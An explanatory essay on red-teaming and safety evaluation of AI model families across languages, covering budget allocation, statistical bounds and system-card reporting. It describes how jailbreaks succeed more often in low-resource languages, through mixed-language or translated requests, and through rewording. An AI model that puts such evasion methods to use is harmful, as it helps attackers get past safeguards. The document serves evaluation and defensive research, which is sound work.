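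Even a good translation can hide failures. Phi-3.5-MoE tended to refuse in English, which the user might not be able to read, but this would look like an ordinary refusal once everything was translated into English. Translating whole messages into one language also leaves out people who mix languages. Singhania and colleagues cite research that found models easier to attack with mixed-language prompts, and Apertus 1.0 tended to break down when users switched languages. Because the attacks are first written in English, they include only the harms that their English-speaking writers thought of.

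These results also depend on the judge. When the researchers replaced Claude with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, the measured success rates were four to five times lower. When they read the conversations themselves, Llama Guard appeared to have missed many unsafe replies. The models were weaker in languages with non-Latin alphabets under both judges, so the difference between the language groups is better supported than any of the percentages.

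### How language and size combine

Researchers have known for several years that models are easier to attack in less common languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in 2023 that attackers could jailbreak GPT-4 using low-resource languages, and Deng and colleagues found a similar weakness with MultiJail. A developer can't tell from either result whether the problem is worse in its smaller models.

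The study by Singhania and colleagues gives some evidence on this because four of its six models were Llama models of different sizes. The table shows the share of conversations in which the attack succeeded.

| Language | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.8% | 40.5% | 27.0% | 41.5% |
| Spanish | 64.5% | 50.4% | 29.3% | 38.0% |
| French | 68.3% | 61.4% | 31.4% | 37.4% |
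| German | 80.1% | 64.4% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
| Arabic | 74.6% | 71.2% | 45.1% | 47.3% |
| Hindi | 87.6% | 80.9% | 51.5% | 54.9% |
| Japanese | 94.2% | 84.9% | 65.4% | 62.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter model was much safer than the 70-billion one when tested in English, but slightly less safe when tested in Japanese. Safety in English is therefore a poor guide to which model in a family is safest in another language.

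Switching language also weakened the smaller models more. Switching from English to Japanese raised the odds of a successful attack about 11-fold for the smallest model, 8-fold for the 3-billion model, 5-fold for the 8-billion model and 2.4-fold for the largest. The pattern is less regular in Arabic, where the 3-billion model had the biggest increase, but the largest model had the smallest increase in Arabic and Hindi too. As in Pal's study, the smaller and larger Llama models come from different releases, which may explain part of the difference. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a flagship's results in Japanese or Hindi hold for a much smaller model in the same family.

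Official support is also an unreliable guide to which languages need testing. Meta listed Hindi among the languages that these models support, but not Arabic or Japanese. Yet all four models were easier to attack in Hindi than in Arabic. The models could also hold a conversation in the unsupported languages, so a developer that tests only supported languages will miss some that people can use.

Capability, by contrast, drops outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) translated a test of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, into ten languages. All seven agents scored 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English when they had three tries at each task, and larger models didn't close the gap. Most of the translation was automatic, so faulty wording may account for some of the drop.

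If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, English is a sensible choice for capability evaluations, because models can probably do the most in English. In safeguard tests, however, English makes a model's safeguards look strongest. A weakness in another language matters even if few people use the model in that language, because attackers who don't speak it may still be able to exploit it. For example, an attacker who speaks only English can translate a request into Hindi and the answer back into English, though the answer may lose some quality.

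### Joint tests by governments

National AI safety institutes have pooled their speakers to test models in languages that one developer or country would struggle to cover. Singapore and Japan led a group that tested models in ten languages, in an exercise that ended around February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how the Japanese team translated a set of safety prompts into all ten languages, ran its own tests in Japanese and compared automated judgements with human ones.

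Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in every language. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the exercise used more than 6,000 translated prompts, with an AI model scoring the answers and people checking the scores. Kenya's team checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis.

Using the same prompts and software for every language makes results easier to compare. But Kenya didn't choose the models or define what counted as a failure, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds no record that it had the right to repeat the tests. Local experts in that position can correct a judge's mistakes in Kiswahili, but they can't easily add a harm the organisers overlooked. The exercise also left out the smaller Gemma 2 models, so it doesn't show how language and model size interact within that family.

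The institutes changed their methods for a later exercise on agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), they adapted English tests, translated them into eight other languages using both people and machines, and had native speakers check the result. They used two AI judges instead of one, and also translated the instructions given to the agents and the judges to see whether the language of the instructions affected the outcome.

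Singapore also ran a regional exercise, the AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, that started from local harms. It covered ten Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries, and used a list of cultural biases designed for the region. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that safeguards were weaker in the regional languages than in English, and that testers found more successful attacks. The number of successful attacks depends partly on how many attempts the testers made in each language, but the finding agrees with the results of the translated attacks on Llama. Repeating the challenge on a flagship and the cheapest model in the same family would show whether the smaller model also loses more of its protection when speakers choose the attacks themselves.

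## How could a fixed testing budget be divided?

A developer with a fixed number of test prompts has to choose between learning a lot about one cell and a little about many. The best choice depends on how much the developer can conclude when testing finds no failures.

### What a clean result proves

If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* prompts produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a bound of about 1% after 300 prompts without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000.

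Other fields have long used this reasoning. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who recommend reporting an upper bound for complications that haven't yet occurred. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), engineers use it to decide how many trials a device must pass to be certified.

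An upper bound doesn't show how much safer a developer should believe its model to be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities, that the model fails at rate *p* or at some lower rate *rp*. Each clean prompt is slightly more likely if the lower rate is the true one, so the evidence builds up slowly. To divide the odds of the higher rate by 1/τ, the developer needs

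*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

clean prompts. Suppose the developer hopes it has halved the failure rate (*r* = 0.5) and wants the odds to shift tenfold in favour of that (τ = 0.1). If the higher rate is 1%, it needs 458 clean prompts. If the higher rate is 0.1%, it needs 4,602.

How far the odds should shift depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer that starts with even odds needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean prompts at 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%.

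A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is evidence that the true rate is lower than 1%. But at much lower rates, a failure is stronger evidence of danger than a clean result is of safety. According to Kaur, the two are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13% for 520 prompts.

### Why some attacks are worth thousands of prompts

An ordinary benchmark prompt provides little evidence of whether a model is safe, because safe and unsafe models both handle it well almost every time. A good attack provides more because it breaks unsafe models much more often than safe ones. Suppose a campaign by skilled testers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since 10% of unsafe models resist the campaign, compared with 90% of safe ones.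 By Kaur's calculation, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence if the failure rate in question were 0.1%, or about 440 if it were 1%.

A campaign with a high attack success rate can still provide little evidence about whether a model is safe. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, failing to break a new model raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only 1.5. Five such campaigns together provide less evidence than one that distinguishes well between safe and unsafe models.

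These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To get them, the developer has to run the campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe and estimate how often the same campaign would break an acceptable one. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. A model family should make the percentages easier to obtain, because the developer can try the campaign on a sibling it already knows to be weak, or on an early version without safeguards.

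A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If an expert sends 100 messages and chooses each one in response to the last answer, the messages aren't independent attempts. To get a second trial, the developer needs another tester to start again without knowing what the first one found.

### Three ways to spend 6,000 prompts

Suppose a developer wants to test three models in five languages for one type of harm, which makes 15 cells, and can run at most 6,000 prompts. The table compares three plans.

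| Plan | Upper bound after a clean result | Chance of missing a 2% failure rate in a given cell |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 on the flagship in English | 0.05% for that cell, none for the other 14 | Practically zero in that cell, 100% in the others |
| 400 in every cell | 0.75% for each cell | 0.03% |
| 100 in every cell, then 4,500 on those that look weak | 3% for a cell that gets no more prompts | 13% |

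Testing only the flagship in English gives the tightest bound on that cell's failure rate, but leaves the developer to make assumptions about the other 14 cells. The even split loses less precision than it seems to. If none of the 6,000 prompts produces a failure, the average failure rate across the 15 cells is also below 0.05%. However, all the failures could be concentrated in one cell, which could then have a rate 15 times as high, or 0.75%.

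That bound holds for all 15 cells at once only if every cell is clean. If some cells fail and the developer reports bounds for the rest, it has selected the best-looking cells, some of which may be clean by chance. A standard correction for 15 comparisons raises the bound for a clean cell to about 1.4%.

Screening every cell with 100 prompts uses 1,500 prompts from the budget. It almost always detects a failure rate of 5%, but misses a rate of 2% about one time in eight. The even split is better for finding weak cells, but screening leaves more of the budget for dealing with them. If three cells look weak, the developer can spend another 1,500 prompts on each, using some to find which requests cause the failures and the rest to check the fix after changing the model.

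False alarms can ruin the screening. If the judge's false-positive rate is 3%, 100 prompts will produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time, so almost every cell will look weak. If the judge raises more false alarms in Hindi than in English, the extra prompts will go to Hindi for the wrong reason. Someone who reads the language should check the apparent failures before the developer moves any of the budget.

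### Weighting cells by use and severity

The bounds weight every cell equally, but cells differ in traffic and in how bad a failure would be. Suppose a sibling has ten times the flagship's traffic and five times its failure rate. The sibling then produces 50 times as many failures, so a flagship failure would have to be 50 times as harmful for the two models to cause the same total harm. This is unlikely for insults or wrong tax advice, but more plausible for help with a cyberattack, where the flagship's answer might work and the sibling's might not.

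Even if two models cause the same total harm, they may not need equal amounts of testing. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide a sample to estimate an overall average as precisely as possible. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give a version that allows for cost:

tests in a cell ∝ weight × spread ÷ √(cost per test).

Here the weight is traffic multiplied by severity. For a pass-fail test, the spread is √[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the failure rate.

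Suppose the flagship fails 1% of the time and the sibling 5%, and each flagship failure is 50 times as harmful. The flagship has a weight of 50 and a spread of about 0.10, and the sibling has a weight of 10 and a spread of about 0.22. If tests cost the same, the flagship should get about 2.3 times as many prompts, because its total harm depends on a few very serious failures and is therefore harder to estimate.

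A difference in cost can reverse this split. If a test on the flagship cost 25 times as much as one on the sibling, which is the price ratio between Sol and Luna, the sibling should get about 2.2 times as many prompts. But if people have to read the answers, most of the cost is their time, which is about the same for both models.

These weights are partly a matter of judgement. A developer may know a model's traffic fairly well from earlier releases, but people can reasonably disagree about whether one kind of failure is 10 or 100 times as bad as another. The developer should try several values and see whether the division changes much.

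### How shared weaknesses change the case for retesting

Results on one model can also change how much testing another needs. Suppose the developer thinks each model has a 20% chance of being weak in a particular language, and that the correlation between weakness in the flagship and weakness in a sibling is ρ. If testing shows the flagship is strong, the sibling's chance of being weak falls to 0.2 × (1 − ρ). If testing shows the flagship is weak, that chance rises to 0.2 + 0.8ρ.

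With a correlation of 0.8, the sibling has a 4% chance of being weak if the flagship does well and an 84% chance if it does badly. With a correlation of 0.3, the chances are 14% and 44%. A higher correlation therefore gives the developer less reason to retest the sibling after a good flagship result and more reason after a bad one. After a bad result, the developer can start by replaying the attacks that worked on the flagship, which takes far fewer than 400 prompts.

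Chang and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.8 between separately pretrained models, but they measured it on individual prompts and between models of equal size, so a developer can't simply apply it to whole cells. Even if it did apply, a good result on the flagship in English would leave a 4% chance of weakness in each of the 14 untested cells. If those chances were independent, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one of the cells was weak.

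### Methods that adjust the budget during testing

The simplest published method is to divide the budget among groups of prompts in proportion to their size. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) divided 200 prompts for each type of attack among categories of harm this way. This keeps the sample representative of the original collection, but the collection may contain many prompts on one subject just because they were easy to write.

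Dividing prompts by group size adds little precision over simple random sampling. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), dividing prompts equally among groups or in proportion to group size both gave about 91% of the squared error of simple random sampling. Using another model to predict which groups' answers would vary most, and testing those groups more, reduced this to about 84%.

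Neyman's rule requires failure rates that testers don't know in advance. Testers can run a small pilot and then concentrate on the groups with the most variable results, but Morikawa and colleagues found that this can be much less accurate than an equal split when errors are rare. In their simulations of five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%, an equal split had 1.36 to 1.49 times the squared error of the best possible division, while the pilot method had 3.8 to 38 times the squared error of that division. If a group shows no errors in the pilot, its spread appears to be zero, so the method gives it hardly any further tests.

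Their own method avoids this by allowing for uncertainty. Before each test, it uses the results so far to randomly draw a plausible spread for every group, then tests the group where another result would help most if those spreads were correct. A group with few results has a wide range of plausible spreads, so the method sometimes draws a high one and tests that group again. The squared error stayed within about 15% of the lowest possible.

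*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a pilot on every task, but combines the results from all tasks to estimate how much each task's results vary. Tasks with no failures in the pilot therefore still get more tries. Across 107 combinations of models and benchmarks, the variance of the final score was on average 12.8% to 33.6% lower than with an even split, depending on the budget. Only one combination did worse, and only slightly. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and programming, so the gains may differ for rare safety failures.

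A red team may care more about finding the worst failures than about estimating an average. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury designed a method for this in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) and tested it on recorded results from an AI agent that handled airline bookings. They gave each of 70 scenarios an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an action that can't be undone. The method draws a plausible failure rate for each scenario, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product.

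With 50 trials, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, compared with 25% for an even split. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and with 700 of the 824 recorded trials, the figures were 99.7% and 81%. A much simpler rule did almost as well with 50 trials, finding 82%. It usually chose the scenario with the highest observed failure rate times impact, and picked one at random 10% of the time.

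Failures were very common in that experiment, though. The paper's cost figures imply that about 40% of trials failed when they were divided evenly. If the failure rate were 1%, 50 trials would usually find no failures, and the method would have almost nothing to learn from. The method is therefore more promising for a weak model in the family than for a flagship that rarely fails. A five-point scale also can't express a 50-fold difference in severity, so developers would need a wider one.

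Other methods adapt the choice of attacker or design the sample around a decision. *Red-Bandit* (2025) shifts automated attacks towards the styles that work best on a particular model, and its designers suggest using it to choose among human testers too. It must try every style enough times early on to avoid settling on the wrong one. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds that the best sample for deciding whether to accept an update can differ from Neyman's, which may neglect the prompts that matter most to the decision.

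For the 6,000-prompt example, the evidence on small pilots supports a first round of more than 100 prompts per cell. With 200 prompts in every cell, the developer would have less than a 2% chance of seeing no failures in a cell with a true failure rate of 2%, and a cell with no observed failures would have an upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. This would leave 3,000 prompts to divide by use, severity and the failures found so far. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend a minimum quota for each group, because a method that aims only for a precise average can neglect small groups that matter for safety or fairness.

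### Estimating failures too rare to count

A language model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to predict failures that haven't yet appeared. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer and measure how quickly that probability rises across the ten riskiest prompts. They then extend the trend to a much larger number of prompts.

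For misuse, 86% of the forecasts made from 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk among 90,000 prompts. This is accurate enough to identify a cell that needs more testing, but not to show that a model is just below a safety limit.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to divide computing power between two models that wrote attacks, one of which needed much more of it per attack. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often overall. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when a wrong choice would waste the most effort.

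A developer with access to a model's weights can also measure rare failures more directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sample from this unsafe version, then weight each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. They could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary testing needs.

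They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewording raised the estimated chance from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A tester who tries one wording many times could measure its risk precisely and still miss another wording that is far more likely to produce a harmful answer.

Testers therefore have to choose between using more prompts and repeating the same ones. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified about 7.5% of prompts for the same size of Llama model, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. Repeating prompts is sensible when a tester needs to know whether a particular request is safe. But 400 different prompts usually give a better estimate of the average failure rate in a cell than 133 prompts run three times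 each, because they cover more wordings.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three assumes independent prompts, but testers often write many prompts from one template. If a model resists one version, it will probably resist the others. With *m* prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, *n* prompts are worth roughly *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent ones.

Suppose the 400 prompts in a cell come from 16 templates, with 25 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 within each template. They provide about as much information as 118 independent prompts, so the upper bound rises from 0.75% to roughly 2.5%. Translating the same 400 prompts into every language also repeats any gap in them across all 15 cells.

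A clean result also puts no bound on failures in real use unless the test prompts represent that use, as Kaur points out. By one measure, the prompts in two public safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came mainly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

An attacker can look for wordings that testers missed, and can try repeatedly. If a model fails on exactly 0.05% of attempts, the tightest bound in the example, an attacker who makes 2,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Adaptive testing can also miss weaknesses, because it moves away from cells that look safe. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn testers not to treat a scenario with few trials and no failures as verified safe, because it is largely unexamined.

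The arithmetic is least useful for severe harms that happen very rarely. Shifting the odds tenfold from a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 towards half that rate takes 46,049 prompts without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, it takes 460,514. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, even a run with no failures can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

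Even if the developer spent all 6,000 prompts on one cell, it would miss a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 about 55% of the time, so no division of the budget can solve this. For such harms, the developer needs expert campaigns that reliably break unsafe models, and capability evaluations of the flagship. If the flagship is below the danger threshold, those evaluations can also cover the weaker models in the family. Funding this work separately makes sense, so that it doesn't reduce the budget for the broad search for more common failures.

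## How should the limits of the testing be reported?

However a developer divides its testing budget, some combinations of model and language will go untested, and readers of the system card should be able to tell them from the combinations that passed. Many cards make this difficult because they describe only the tests the developer ran, so readers can easily assume that a model or language with no reported problems has none.

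### Saying that one model stands in for another

A proxy claim is most useful when it names both models and gives a reason. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called its safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the same model with extra computing power for working on an answer in parallel. OpenAI said it therefore hadn't rerun the tests on the pro version.

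OpenAI made an exception for biology and measured the pro version directly, since parallel computing can raise a model's scores and gpt-5-thinking was already close to the High threshold. This is a sensible way to use a proxy, because OpenAI ran the extra test where the result was most likely to affect its decision.

The claim is less certain for refusals than it looks, because parallel attempts can change how often a harmful answer reaches the user, even though both versions have had the same safety training. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 1% of tries, and a pro version writes eight answers and shows the most detailed one. If the harmful answer is always the most detailed, the failure rate rises to 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. If the selection step rejects harmful answers, the rate falls. Running the same few hundred prompts on both versions would help show which happens.

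Two months before GPT-5, OpenAI released o3-pro without its own system card. It explained that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so the o3 card contained the full safety details. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, objected that a system card is supposed to cover more than the model. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should have said so. OpenAI came close to giving such an explanation in the GPT-5 card.

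The dispute returned in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a card and GPT-5.4 Pro without one. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a blog post, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks and that, as far as the post's writers knew, nobody had tested its safety. They later added that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. OpenAI may have tested Pro without publishing a card, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had measured Pro separately in biology, as it had for GPT-5. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI again stated the proxy claim openly and said it tested the Pro version separately where the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

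OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model. This is a claim of exemption. It doesn't name a tested model whose results apply to GPT-4.1, as a proxy claim would, so readers have no other model's card to check it against.

Even a good proxy claim applies only to the models named in it. The GPT-5 family also had mini and nano versions, and ChatGPT switched people to a mini version when they reached their usage limits. OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside testers had spent over 5,000 hours on its red-teaming campaigns, which it designed to assess gpt-5-thinking. Users of a mini version can't learn from a single total how long anyone spent attacking it, or in which languages.

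### When two success rates are comparable

If a developer publishes attack success rates for several models, readers will compare them. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the rates must estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared. Their example of failure is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one, which won't show which treatment is better however many patients take part. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate must accurately measure what the testers intended.

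To make attack success rates coherent, the researchers recommend that testers define a threat model that states what counts as a successful attack, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and what resources and access the attacker has. A developer that gave attackers ten tries on its small model and one on its flagship would be using two threat models, so it couldn't conclude from the rates that the small model was weaker.

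A test can be invalid because its prompts aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a published comparison of jailbreaks. They judged that answering was clearly against OpenAI's policy for one prompt, borderline for seven, and clearly allowed for two. A model that answered all ten would appear to fail completely. In a comparison within a family, the model that refused more harmless questions would look safer.

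The researchers also found that studies often define success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. Other people usually can't correct these problems later unless the testers recorded each attempt in detail. A developer should therefore keep those records for every model, even if it publishes only totals. As Kaur points out, a failure rate depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model and the choice of prompts, so the developer should publish these with the rate.

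### Pal's checklist

Pal recommends six reporting practices for safety tests. Pal's own study of twelve models followed some of them better than others, as the table shows.

| Practice | Reason | Pal's own study |
|---|---|---|
| Report success rates with and without jailbreaks, with confidence intervals, and the log-odds shift when models differ in strength | Plain requests understate the risk | Reported for all twelve models |
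| Report the judge's error rates for each model, and how correcting them changes the conclusions | A judge may make more mistakes on weaker models | Measured agreement with one person, but assumed the error rates used for the correction |
| Report incoherent replies, raw counts and the number of valid replies | A confused reply isn't a refusal | Reported incoherent replies, but some intervals fit about 370 replies instead of 400 |
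| Use the same randomness and length settings, fix the hosting provider, repeat hosted runs at least three times, and record model names and dates | The setup may explain a difference between models | Used different default settings and let a gateway choose the provider |
| Don't use size as a stand-in for safety; consider training history | Training can matter more than size | Found two models that didn't fit the size trend |
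| Record where the tester's requests came from | A service might treat regions differently | Compared five cities |

The last item is probably the least important. Pal sent identical jailbreak prompts through connections in Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin and detected no effect of location on their success. However, the test could only have detected a difference for a single city if it was at least about 5 to 8 percentage points. Most requests also passed through a gateway that may have hidden the city from the company running the model.

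For a model family, the checklist also needs to cover language, whether the product's filters were on, and separate results for each type of harm. In Pal's data, jailbreaks succeeded against the smallest Qwen model on 88.3% of cybercrime requests, compared with 54.4% of requests close to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer that tested only the weapons topics would miss that the model is more vulnerable on cybercrime.

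### Reporting standards and audits

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a more detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a developer can meet each one partially or in full.

The criterion on model versions is especially useful for families. A developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had the full set of safeguards. If it tested only versions that differ from the released one, it must estimate the difference in capability to get full credit. Applied to a family, this rule would require at least a rough comparison between two models whenever a developer uses one's test results as a proxy for the other's.

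Developers should also report the number of runs, the statistical uncertainty and how they drew out the model's abilities. STREAM includes questions about what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

The standard covers how well tests are reported, not how good they are, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test thoroughly. It also doesn't cover red-teaming, though many of the same questions apply.

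In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to audit three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

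Together, the companies did better than any one of them alone. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one report partially met the requirement, so the companies could improve by copying one another. No report met any of the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the specific results that would have led to a different conclusion.

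Missing details can hide real differences between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which it ran in an easier form with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which helped design the test, later ran the harder form it recommends, where a model must find every correct choice. On that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that used the easier form to compare a flagship with another model in its family could wrongly conclude that they were equally capable.

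This audit is weak evidence about the cards of 2026. It covers only three reports, all published before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. But they chose companies that were among the most open about these tests, so the average report in 2025 was probably worse than these three.

Reporting on a smaller model could be even thinner. *EvalCards* (2025) examines what Google published about Gemini Flash 2.0. The documentation listed languages the model was "trained to work on" without stating whether Google had tested its performance in them. A customer could easily have mistaken this for a list of tested languages. The release announcement mentioned an internal safety review but gave no concrete findings, detailed red-teaming procedures or benchmarks from it.

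### Keeping the record up to date

A developer may change a model without changing its name, so test results need dates. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the updated model's safety results with those of the 15 August version. Naming the dated version lets readers see which results the update has replaced. But OpenAI published the addendum 24 days after the update, when people were already using the new model.

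A model's reported scores can also differ from one card to the next. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI warns that its figures for existing models such as o3 come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch. Anyone who compares o3's scores across two cards may therefore be comparing two versions of o3.

OpenAI added a dated section to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, more than eight months after release. A full change log would also list each correction with the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. Developers can also revise their safety rules without announcing it, and *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure these undisclosed changes.

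Users will find failures that the developer missed. Apertus has a public issue repository for reporting them. For a model family, each report should give the model, version and language, and the developer should record whether it tried the same input on the other models. Users should report a working jailbreak to the developer privately first, so that the developer can fix the problem before others copy the attack.

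### A statement for an invented family

Suppose a developer releases three models, Heron Large, Medium and Small, in five languages. It has tested whether they help with fraud and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. The table below shows how many fraud prompts produced a confirmed failure.

| Model | English | Spanish | Hindi | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0 of 400 | 1 of 400 | 3 of 400 | 2 of 400 | Not tested |
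| Medium | 2 of 400 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Small | 6 of 400 | Not tested | 21 of 400 | Not tested | Not tested |

The rest of the statement explains where these numbers come from and what the developer concludes about the empty cells.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Versions | Large and Medium, builds of 4 May. Small, build of 11 May, stored in 4 bits. All are identical to the released versions. |
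| Fraud test | 2,800 attempts, using 400 separately written prompts in each of seven cells, one try each. Product filters on, default reasoning setting. |
| Scoring | Automated judge. Fluent speakers checked every apparent failure and 50 replies per cell that the judge had marked safe. They found two missed failures, both from Small in Hindi. |
| Human red-teaming | 120 hours on Large in English and Hindi, 16 hours on Small in English, none on Medium. Product filters on. |
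| Biology | Experts tested Large in English with filters off and maximum reasoning. It was below the danger threshold. |
| Proxy claim for biology | Large stands in for Medium and Small. On the same 200-question benchmark, with filters off and maximum reasoning, Large scored 61%, Medium 48% and Small 33%. |
| Proxy claim for fraud | Large stands in for Medium in Spanish. Fifty of the strongest attacks on Large, tried ten times each on Medium, all failed. Attacks that work only on Medium could have escaped this check. |
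| No claim | The other seven untested fraud cells. |
| Retest | After any change to the weights, including their precision, or to the filters or tools; when an untested language reaches 5% of a model's traffic; after a confirmed jailbreak on any of the three models; otherwise after six months. |

A bank that wants to serve customers in Hindi can see that Small failed seven times as often as Large. Because the two results are so far apart, neither clearly indicates how Medium would perform in Hindi, so the developer makes no claim about it. The proxy claim for Spanish is the weakest part of the statement, but readers can see the evidence and decide whether to accept it.

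The scoring row shows that the judge missed two failures in a sample of 50 of Small's Hindi replies. This suggests that it missed about 15 among all of them, which would raise the failure rate from about 5% to 9%, although a sample of 50 leaves that estimate very uncertain. The small sample also limits what the developer can claim about Large in English, because finding no missed failures in 50 replies rules out only a miss rate above about 6%. To support the 0.75% upper bound that 400 clean prompts would normally give, people would have to read all 400 replies.

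Most of this information should already be in the developer's testing records. Working out which cells the developer can make claims about takes more thought, but it can do much of that before testing begins, using Kaur's calculations.

### Would a list of gaps help attackers?

The main objection to such a statement is that it shows attackers where nobody has looked. Someone planning a fraud could read the table and start with Small in Arabic. Pal recognises a similar risk in publishing which models are weakest, but thinks the benefit to people who must choose a model outweighs the risk.

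For fraud, keeping the gaps secret probably wouldn't protect much. An attacker could try 20 prompts in each of the 15 cells with only 300 requests. In a cell where 5% of prompts produce a failure, 20 prompts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Secrecy would still help somewhat if the developer bans accounts that send many harmful requests, because a list of gaps would help an attacker waste fewer attempts. It would hardly help for a model that people can download and test privately.

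Customers have much more to lose from secrecy. A small clinic with Arabic-speaking patients can't run its own red-teaming campaign, and it may assume that the developer has tested every language the product supports. If it knows that Arabic went untested, it can choose another model, have an Arabic speaker test this one or keep a person involved. Publishing what went untested also gives the developer a reason to test it.

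The objection is stronger when a single success could do enormous harm, or when the developer knows about a weakness and hasn't fixed it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

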